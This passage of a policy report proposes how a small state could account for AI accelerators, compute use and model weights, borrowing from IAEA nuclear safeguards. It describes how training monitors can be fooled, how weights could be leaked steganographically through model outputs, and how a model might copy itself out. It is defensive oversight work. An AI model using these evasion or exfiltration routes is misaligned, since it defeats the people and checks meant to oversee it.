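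Both methods try to recognise training, whereas the approach closest to nuclear safeguards starts from the operator's declaration. Kimpson (2026) tested this approach on the same kind of chip in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded the current while the chip answered requests or sat idle, the work its operator would declare, and fitted a statistical model to those recordings alone. The monitor raised an alarm when the current didn't resemble them. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training, including training disguised in five different ways. When Kimpson embedded 188 episodes of training in declared work, the monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

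The monitor's weak point is the reference recording. If the inspectors forget to record some declared activity, the monitor raises constant alarms, which are a nuisance but visible. If the operator runs training during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and raise no alarm. A state gains the same advantage by leaving uranium out of its initial report to the IAEA. Kimpson proposes supervising the recording and afterwards running known training from time to time to check that the alarm still works. Like an anomaly under IAEA safeguards, an alarm is a reason to ask questions and doesn't prove a violation.

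The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One event is too few for a reliable rate, but if 5,000 accelerators each had such a probe with the same false alarm rate, the site would produce about 570 false alarms an hour. An office with two officials couldn't follow up even one hour's alarms. The test also covered only one small model on one chip. A real site would need some way to combine signals from many chips before anyone called an inspector.

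A single meter on the whole building would be more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that looks for the rhythm of large training runs, in which thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. In five-minute observations, the method found at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. Only one of eight disguises defeated it, and a day's observation still caught at least 87 per cent of runs using the strongest version of that disguise. In small-scale tests, the disguise also roughly doubled, or more than tripled, the compute needed for training. All the power data were simulated, so the method still needs a test at a real data centre. An ordinary electricity bill would not be enough, because the method needs at least two readings a second.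 *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also finds that even 10,000 H100s, which draw about ten megawatts, look from outside like any other large industrial user.

Power is a poor measure of how much work the chips did. In the A100 measurements, the energy per operation varied 25-fold with the number format and the values in the calculation. The same three researchers calculated how much undeclared work a perfect power meter could miss, as a share of the machine's capacity in the declared format. The worst case was 1.16, which exceeds 1 because hidden work can run in a faster format. A schedule they constructed hid at least 0.41. The share fell to 0.059 when the inspector could also re-run the declared work under known conditions and the other restrictions were at their tightest.

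The invented site's accelerators could perform 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations in the quarter at full speed. At a share of 0.41, a power meter couldn't rule out a hidden run above the EU threshold. Even a share of 0.059 would leave room for 2.3 × 10²⁴ hidden operations, eight times the unexplained amount in the balance. The site would have the same problem as the large reprocessing plant, where measurement error alone can cover a significant quantity of plutonium. These figures are rough because they apply results for an A100 to a newer chip.

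Re-running jobs is a much more precise check. Two runs of the same model often differ in the last digits, which would let a cheating operator blame any mismatch on rounding. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a trained model's outputs are identical to the last bit if the second run uses the same weights, type of chip, software and batch size (the number of requests the chip handles together), except with a few methods of compressing models. Only the batch size keeps changing, so the operator would have to log one extra number per step. For jobs that an inspector can re-run, the expected gap is then zero, as it is for fuel elements.

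The inspector still needs to know that the logs contain every job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would compute a short digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would keep the data, and the inspector would later request a random selection and check it against the fingerprints. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were. The same arithmetic applies to sampling serial numbers. The gateway is only a design so far, although the paper estimates that a small engineering team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

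A small state can't build any of this, but it can require the operator to keep scheduling logs, counter readings and batch sizes for a fixed period, just as nuclear operators must keep their records for five years. If a tested method becomes available in 2028, inspectors could apply parts of it to jobs run in 2027.

### Why a balance fails for model weights

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a single pocket-sized drive, and a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, a common size at the edge of a data centre, could send it abroad in 80 seconds.

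Suppose the invented site has two stored copies of such a model at the start of the year, receives none, sends none out and finds two at the end:

2 + 0 − 0 − 2 = 0

Nuclear accounting relies on the fact that someone who takes eight kilograms of plutonium leaves eight kilograms less behind. If a technician stole model weights by copying the file, the original would remain, so an inventory would find nothing missing and better measurement wouldn't help.

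Legitimate copies are also hard to count. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model has to be spread over at least 13 H100s, which takes two servers. A company that serves the model from 400 servers is running 200 copies at once, and it may add 50 in the afternoon and delete them at night. A count would be out of date within the hour and would not show the authority whether a copy had been stolen.

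A model that serves the public has to send out text, and an attacker inside the system could hide pieces of the weights in the choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a separate server that checks whether the answers are ones the model would normally give. With this check, a theft that would have taken two days takes more than a year. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a test that can run after every answer while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm below a set level. Some attacks that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or part of one) went undetected for at least 250 answers.

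Leaking one terabyte at 0.03 bits per token would take about 270 trillion tokens, or more than eight years at a million tokens a second. The check therefore works well against slow leaks of a large model, but does nothing to stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

### What a custody record can contain

A state can still record who is responsible for a set of weights and where they are supposed to be. The record would resemble a register of secret documents more than a nuclear material ledger.

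| Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | Distinguishes successive versions, which may differ greatly in ability |
| File fingerprint | Shows whether a file found elsewhere is the same one |
| Declared storage sites, including backups | Makes a copy anywhere else a breach by definition |
| Custodian at each site | Names the person who must answer questions |
| Access log | Lists who read the file, when, and how much of it |
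| Security standard and date of the last outside test | Fixes what the custodian promised to do |
| Transfers, with the receiver's confirmation | Ties each authorised copy to a new custodian |
| Breach reports | Start an investigation while the logs still exist |

The fingerprint is a short string of characters that standard software calculates from the whole file. If one parameter in a trillion changes, the string becomes completely different. The authority can therefore identify the model without holding a copy, which matters to a company that wouldn't trust a small government office with its most valuable asset. An inspector can recalculate the fingerprint during an inspection, because a fast storage system reads a terabyte in a few minutes. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system that signs a record of each training job and stores fingerprints of the data and the finished model,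 so that others can later check whether a file has changed.

A matching fingerprint proves that two files are identical. A thief can avoid a match by training the stolen model a little further or rounding its parameters, so the absence of a match proves very little. Companies alter their own models in the same ways, so the custodian has to register each new version worth protecting.

The EU already has a breach-reporting rule that others could copy. The Commission's guidelines treat the theft of a model's parameters, including when the model copies itself out, as a serious incident that the provider must report. The duty applies to models with systemic risk, and the provider may not be the company that runs the data centre. A small state should put the same duty on the custodian in its territory, and could borrow the 72-hour deadline that states have for telling the IAEA about a lost uranium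 source.

The access log needs the most care, since the people best placed to steal the weights often administer the computers. An administrator who can read the weights file can probably also edit the log. The custodian should send each day's entries to a separate system that these administrators can't change, or send a daily fingerprint of the log to the authority. If someone later deleted a line, the log would no longer match the copy or the fingerprint.

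### Published weights

Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A custody record for such a model would be pointless because it has no single custodian and private individuals may hold lawful copies. The AI Act exempts some open models from part of its duties, but only if the weights are public and people may use, change and redistribute them.

The IAEA ends safeguards on nuclear material that has been used up, diluted until it is of no further use, or scattered so widely that nobody could practicably recover it. Published model weights can't be recovered either, but they remain as useful as before. The state can close the account with a final entry that gives the date, publisher and fingerprint, though it can't conclude that the risk has ended. If a company then trains a published model further in private, the result is a new file with a custodian, and the state can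 include it in its records.

### Whether the record is worth keeping

A sceptic can argue that a register of model weights is worthless because it can't detect copying. Unlike nuclear accounts, it can't give timely warning of a theft or deter thieves with the risk of detection. It could also do harm by giving thieves a list of targets and letting a government announce that every model is accounted for when it can't know. A dishonest state could keep perfect records and still give a copy to its own army.

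Even when records of who held and accessed model weights fail to reveal a theft, they can help investigators if it comes to light in another way. Sometimes a stolen model turns up for sale, a foreign company's product behaves suspiciously like it, or an employee confesses. Without records, an investigator may face several companies in several countries, each of which can plausibly blame another. Records may show that only two sites ever held that version, that eleven people had access, and that one of them read the entire terabyte on a Sunday. Governments keep registers of secret papers for the same reason, although anyone with a phone can photograph a page.

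A custodian who has signed for a set of weights, and who will lose a licence if a breach goes unreported, also has a reason to pay for better security before any theft. This effect is probably modest, and there is no direct evidence for it with model weights. It depends on logs that the custodian can't alter without detection.

The sceptic's points are best taken as reasons to limit what the record covers and what a government claims for it. The record should cover only important unpublished models, such as those above the EU threshold, which in a small state might be two or three files. The authority should hold the fingerprints and the custodians' names and leave the exact server locations with the custodians. The authority should never issue the equivalent of the IAEA's annual conclusion, because it can know only who had charge of the weights and whether they have reported a loss.

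The chip register could miss a thief running stolen weights, because a one-terabyte model can run on two servers with 16 H100s in total. That is a quarter of the size at which the invented country starts to register data centres.

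## Setting up the national authority for AI accounts

The national authority has to keep the chip register, the compute balances and the custody records for weights. The invented country has a data centre with 5,000 accelerators and no AI regulator, but its customs service, telecoms regulator and data protection office probably have staff who could help. By the estimates below, three officials could do the work even if a second site of the same size opened.

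### Six things to put in place

The six areas that IAEA advisory missions review also work as a checklist for setting up the authority. The nuclear figures in the last column are for 2018 and 2019.

| Area | Minimum for AI accounts | Nuclear weakness it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | A right to demand records and enter sites without notice | Laws that did not cover all safeguards matters, in about a quarter of states |
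| Accounting rules | One size threshold, one list of fields, a yearly stocktaking | Signs of bias or poor accounting in 21 material balance areas |
| Customs link | Serial numbers with every import, approval for every export | Exports that the authority never heard about |
| Secure database | A log of every change, and a copy in another building | 36 annual accounting reports that 12 states still owed |
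| Inspections | At least two people who may inspect, and a duty to follow up | Operators' figures that 20 states could barely check |
| Staff and budget | A named contact, a trained deputy, money fixed in advance | No responsive contact in a quarter of states with small quantities protocols |

The country can copy the AI authority's legal powers from the list that IAEA reviewers use for nuclear authorities. The reviewers ask whether an authority can issue binding rules, enter premises at any time, obtain documents within a reasonable time, require prompt notice of losses and punish violations. The AI authority needs all of these powers over anyone who imports, sells, repairs or runs accelerators. A law that covered only cloud providers would miss companies with chips on their own premises. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these companies use no intermediary,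 whereas financial regulators can monitor money through banks.

Parliament should write the authority's powers into the law and leave numbers such as chip thresholds to a regulation. A regulation is easier to amend, and chip performance may double before a parliament amends a law.

Accounting rules can start with the operator's own procedures. The IAEA's 2018 guide to national safeguards infrastructure describes a country where a nuclear operator must submit a manual of its accounting procedures three months before starting up. A data centre operator could submit a similar manual before switching on its first server.

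The authority shouldn't assume that a large, wealthy operator keeps accurate counts. After accounting problems at the Millstone nuclear power plant in the United States, the American regulator inspected 73 sites with spent fuel. It found violations at about three-quarters of them, and every one of those sites had left some of its material out of the yearly inventory. The problems involved loose rods, fragments, pellets and instruments, but no intact fuel assemblies. The equivalents at a data centre are the parts in the spares cupboard and on the repair bench, so the stocktaking rule should mention both places.

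The national authority needs a written agreement with customs that states who sends the serial numbers, how quickly, and who acts when they don't match. One state in the IAEA guide made separate agreements with its foreign ministry, its customs office and its universities.

A spreadsheet could hold five thousand entries, and one of the five nuclear authorities in an IAEA survey keeps its accounts that way. But an official can alter or copy a spreadsheet without leaving a trace, and a list of serial numbers with rack positions would help a thief. The operator could keep the positions and send the authority a daily fingerprint of the file that holds them, as with the access logs for model weights.

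To enforce inspections, the state needs a penalty it would be willing to use. Closing the only large data centre would hurt hundreds of customers, so the company knows the government won't do it. Threatening to hold up the company's next shipment of accelerators is more credible, because the delay would cost the company money without hurting its customers.

### Three posts and a year's work

The IAEA survey gives a rough guide to staffing. The five authorities each had two to five operational staff for safeguards, who spent 20 to 60 per cent of their time on it, equivalent to between 0.4 and 3 full-time posts. The authority at the top of the range tracked more than 21,000 batches of nuclear material at facilities, and the one at the bottom tracked about 120.

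The estimates below assume two sites like the invented one, each with 590 chip movements a year, plus about 30 smaller holders, dealers and repair shops.

| Yearly task | Assumption | Person-days (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Recording chip movements | 1,180 at 15 minutes each | 37 |
| Watching and testing stocktakings | 2 sites, 15 days each | 30 |
| Visits without notice | 8 visits, 3 days each with the write-up | 24 |
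| Compute balances | 8 a year, 5 days each | 40 |
| Smaller holders | 30, at a day and a half each | 45 |
| Matching with customs and suppliers | 2 days a month | 24 |
| Custody records for weights | 2 or 3 models | 10 |
| Licences and rules | | 60 |
| Investigations | | 60 |
| Training | 15 days per person | 45 |
| Management, budget and reports | | 100 |
| Total | | 475 |

If each official works 200 days a year after leave and holidays, two officials provide 400 working days and three provide 600. Two could maintain the chip register, but they would fall behind if they also had to keep the compute balances and custody records. Three could do all of this and have about 125 days left to handle a smuggling case or cover a resignation.

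The head should be a lawyer or an experienced regulator, who drafts the rules and deals with ministries and foreign governments. An accounts officer with bookkeeping and database skills runs the register. The inspector should have worked in a data centre, because someone who has replaced faulty accelerators knows where the old ones go. All three should be able to cover for each other, and two officials from customs or the telecoms regulator should train with them so they can help. Each of the five authorities in the IAEA survey could call on one to six such helpers.

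The inspector will be the hardest person to hire and keep, since the data centre probably pays more. One nuclear authority funds its recruits' graduate degrees if they agree to stay for twice as long as the degree takes. The IAEA guide also suggests hiring recent retirees from foreign regulators to draft rules and set up the accounts while local staff learn. A country with a university could pay the computer science department to check the operators' logs.

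The office might cost 400,000 dollars a year, depending mostly on local salaries. Two sites with 10,000 accelerators between them could cover this with an annual fee of 40 dollars per accelerator, less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly 50,000 dollars that each accelerator in Malaysia's seized servers was worth. The treasury should collect the fee at a rate fixed in law and fund the office from the general budget, because a company that paid the office directly could leave its inspectors short of money by paying late.

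### The first three years

| Period | Work | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 3 | Name the authority and a contact. Ask operators for serial numbers and tell them to keep their scheduling logs | Someone answers every letter within a week |
| Months 4 to 12 | Fill two posts, sign the customs agreement, count the large sites, draft the law | The authority can say within a day which chips a given company owns |
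| Year 2 | Bring the law into force, fill the third post, register smaller holders, start visits without notice | Every gap in the stocktaking has an explanation or an open file |
| Year 3 | Add compute balances and custody records, invite outside reviewers | An outsider can trace a sample of entries back to delivery notes |

The law comes in the second year because it takes time to pass, and waiting for it would delay the first count. Until then, an operator may refuse a request for information, but the government can use the permits it already issues. A site with 5,000 accelerators needs planning permission, a power connection of more than six megawatts and often a tax concession, and the government can attach an accounting condition to each.

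The state has the most influence over a company before construction starts. Afterwards, the company has its building and grid connection, and the government has jobs to protect.

### A light regime for states with few accelerators

A country with only a few hundred accelerators doesn't need three officials. The revised small quantities protocol could serve as a model for which duties to keep and which to suspend. For illustration, a country could suspend those duties if all its registered accelerators total less than about 760 H100s, the threshold in the US rule on remote access.

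| Duty | Light regime | Full regime |
|---|---|---|
| Name an authority and a contact | Yes | Yes |
| Make a first count of registered sites | Yes | Yes |
| Report imports and exports | Once a year | Imports on arrival, exports in advance |
| Give notice of a new large data centre | When the government decides to allow it | The same |
| Admit inspectors | Yes | Yes |
| Report losses | Yes | Yes |
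| Keep custody records for important unpublished weights | Yes | Yes |
| Report a yearly stocktaking | Suspended | Yes |
| Report compute balances | Suspended | Yes |

The authority would still need custody records, because a country with two suitable servers could run a stolen one-terabyte model. One half-time official with a trained deputy could probably do the rest of the work. The official can keep the reports for the government's own use until a future agreement requires sending them to an international body.

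The original 1974 protocol is the version to avoid because, applied to accelerators, it would let a government declare itself small without counting anything, refuse inspectors, and give notice of a new data centre only 180 days before the chips arrived. By then construction would be well advanced and the chips on order. The limit of 760 H100s is only 95 servers, so one delivery could take a country past it. The light regime should therefore end when the government decides to allow the data centre.

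A loophole in a founding text is also hard to close. When the IAEA's Board revised the protocol, each of the 76 states with one in force had to agree to the new text, and 13 still had the old version twenty years later.

### When the state owns or courts the operator

One country described in the IAEA's 2018 guide moved its safeguards authority from the ministry of trade and energy to the environment ministry, to separate it from the nuclear industry. For AI, the equivalent of the energy ministry is the ministry or investment agency that attracted the data centre.

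In a country that has a data protection office, that office is probably the best place to put the authority. It is often independent by law and already demands records from companies, though it will have to hire an engineer. The telecoms regulator has engineers but may also be responsible for attracting investment. Customs officers know what is imported but seldom visit the buildings where goods are kept after clearance.

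Putting the nuclear regulator inside the health ministry was a tolerable compromise for a poor country with one hospital. A similar arrangement is riskier for AI, because the data centre may be the country's largest foreign investment ever, and a minister who learns of a shortage in the accounts has good reasons not to report it.

Separation is weaker still if the state owns the operator, because the same cabinet controls both the authority and the operator. It helps if the head of the authority serves a fixed term and reports to parliament, and if a neighbouring country sends an inspector to each stocktaking. The authority's accounts can also be compared with the manufacturer's sales figures, which the government can't edit. These measures wouldn't stop a government determined to hide a data hall, but hiding it would require more people to lie.

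A company that the state is still trying to attract can threaten to build in a neighbouring country instead. Neighbouring states could remove most of that threat by agreeing on the same few accounting conditions. The fee of 40 dollars per accelerator is too small to determine where a company builds.

### Foreign law and trade secrets

A foreign operator has to obey its home government, which may change its orders overnight. In June 2026, after a US export-control decision, the AI company Anthropic switched off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that Dutch and European users had lost access solely because of that decision, and that Europe had no say in it and no way to appeal. A small state can't prevent this, but it should require the operator to report any foreign order that affects the site, unless the order forbids disclosure.

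The operator may also say that its home country's law prevents it from handing over records. The licence should therefore belong to a local company with a responsible person living in the country, and the authority should first ask for information that foreign law is less likely to protect, such as serial numbers and hours of use by chip model. If the operator still refuses, it is a matter for the two governments.

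Some of the records already exist abroad, in the reports that sellers file under the November rule. As a licence condition, the authority could require the operator to obtain a copy from the seller.

Foreign officials may also inspect sites in person. When the United States created a special authorisation for foreign data centres in 2024, its agencies said they would consider whether an applicant agreed to on-site checks by US officials, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. They also expected the host government to give assurances about the technology. Without a register, a government would be giving assurances about technology it hasn't checked. It should at least ask for its own inspector to accompany the US officials and see what they find.

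Companies also object to disclosure for commercial reasons. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai criticised a draft US rule that would probably have required prior approval for projects with more than 1,000 chips. It called the review largely one-way, because applicants would have to give the government highly sensitive information, including the data centre's purpose, while the government revealed little in return.

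The authority can partly answer this objection by leaving customers' data and code alone. Its officials should also face penalties for leaks and a waiting period before they join a competitor.

In a small state, publishing the national total of accelerators can reveal a single company's stock if that company owns nearly all of them. Large states don't have this problem and can normally publish their totals safely. A small state's authority could instead publish a range, such as 4,000 to 6,000, or last year's figure.

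### Reviews that keep up with the hardware

An IAEA advisory mission takes three to five years from the first request to the follow-up, and an accelerator commonly stays on the books for about five. A review of AI accounts on that schedule would be finished only when the operator was about to replace the chips it covered.

The authority's legal powers, independence and staffing will change little in four years, so a full mission every few years suits them. The list of chip models, the threshold and the scripts that read serial numbers change faster and need a check about every six months. Two small states could do these checks for each other by video call, with a short visit once a year. The IAEA already allows remote reviews of progress on an action plan.

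No international body offers advisory missions on AI accounts, let alone a multi-year programme like COMPASS. The realistic substitute is for two neighbouring states to advise each other, which they could start doing without a treaty.

### Who would receive the accounts today

As of the start of December 2026, no treaty or international body calls for states to provide accounts of their accelerators, compute or model weights. EU rules place duties on companies that provide models. The United States asks for more reporting than any other supplier state, but companies file the reports, and none covers all the accelerators, compute and model weights in a host country.

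The US government has come closer to a general reporting system before, with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers and set security and reporting conditions for AI chip exports, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), which lists it as defunct. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June 2026 that it had still not issued a replacement. The November rule now covers some of the same issues for five countries.

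Governments have begun to discuss an international recipient for national AI accounts. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards for advanced AI and verify compliance. Singapore and Norway were among those that signed, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

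Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)), but did not list national accounts of chips.

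Some companies want a recipient too. OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in AI development, a week after its rival Anthropic made a similar statement (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). But The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, and that the agreement President Trump reached with AI executives in September relies mainly on self-regulation.

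### What the proposals would ask of a national office

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most demanding text. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would have to locate its large chip clusters, bring them together at monitored sites and submit a register of them. It would also have to give 14 days' notice of every planned transfer of AI chips, including domestic ones, and admit inspectors to data centres, transport hubs and records. National officials would work alongside the inspectors and accompany chips in transit.

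The invented country would need most of its first year to produce a register under the plan above, so a state that started from nothing when the treaty took effect would miss the deadline. The notice period would have little effect on the site's capacity. If each of its 150 faulty accelerators a year stood idle for an extra 14 days, the site would lose about 50,000 accelerator-hours, or 0.1 per cent of the year's capacity, and spares would reduce the loss. The effect on the authority's workload would be larger, because it would have to approve or forward each notice in time.

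*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes oversight modelled on the IAEA, with extra scrutiny for anyone who fails to submit a scheduled report. Such a rule would be hard on weak offices. It would have brought extra scrutiny to all 23 states that sent no additional protocol declarations in 2019. An AI agreement with this rule would need a programme of help from the start, and a small state should ask for one during the negotiations.

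Other proposals assume a competent national office without describing one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a government may be the party that has to prove compliance, and its declarations come before any verification. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only whether the technical methods would work and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which would be most of the office's work.

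*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that states accept safeguards in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Benin set up a regulator because it wanted radiotherapy, and an AI agreement would need to offer something comparable. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. If access to a pool depended on keeping accounts of it, a small state would have its own reason to keep them well.

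### Whether to start before there is an agreement

A finance minister could reasonably refuse to pay for an office whose reports nobody has asked for. The format of those reports is also unknown, since an agreement might limit total operations, operations per second or total processing performance. Several of the most important governments have not endorsed the idea of a verification body. Investors may prefer a country that doesn't require them to disclose anything, and a badly protected register would be worse than none. If a country has only a dozen civil servants to spare, assigning three of them to a hospital might do more good than assigning them to this office.

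The supporters' best argument is that the accounts are useful even without a treaty. Malaysia already needs a list of its chip importers, and a government that can show where its chips are is more likely to avoid the tighter licensing that the United States may impose on countries that tolerate evasion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that many methods for checking a treaty also work for domestic rules.

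A state can start keeping records before the reporting format is settled, because a record of each chip's model, owner and hours can be converted to any of the three units later. Compute is one of the most promising things to verify, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so a chip register would probably fit whatever agreement emerged. If the state waits, it can still count chips next year, but it can't recover scheduling logs that operators have deleted.

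The first year's work is the easiest to justify because it needs two officials and commits the country to very little. If the invented country begins in January 2027, it can review the work at Guterres's deadline that November, before the government has to pay for a third official. The compute balances and custody records are harder to justify without a recipient or a domestic law that uses them. They can wait until the third year or longer, as long as the operators keep their logs.
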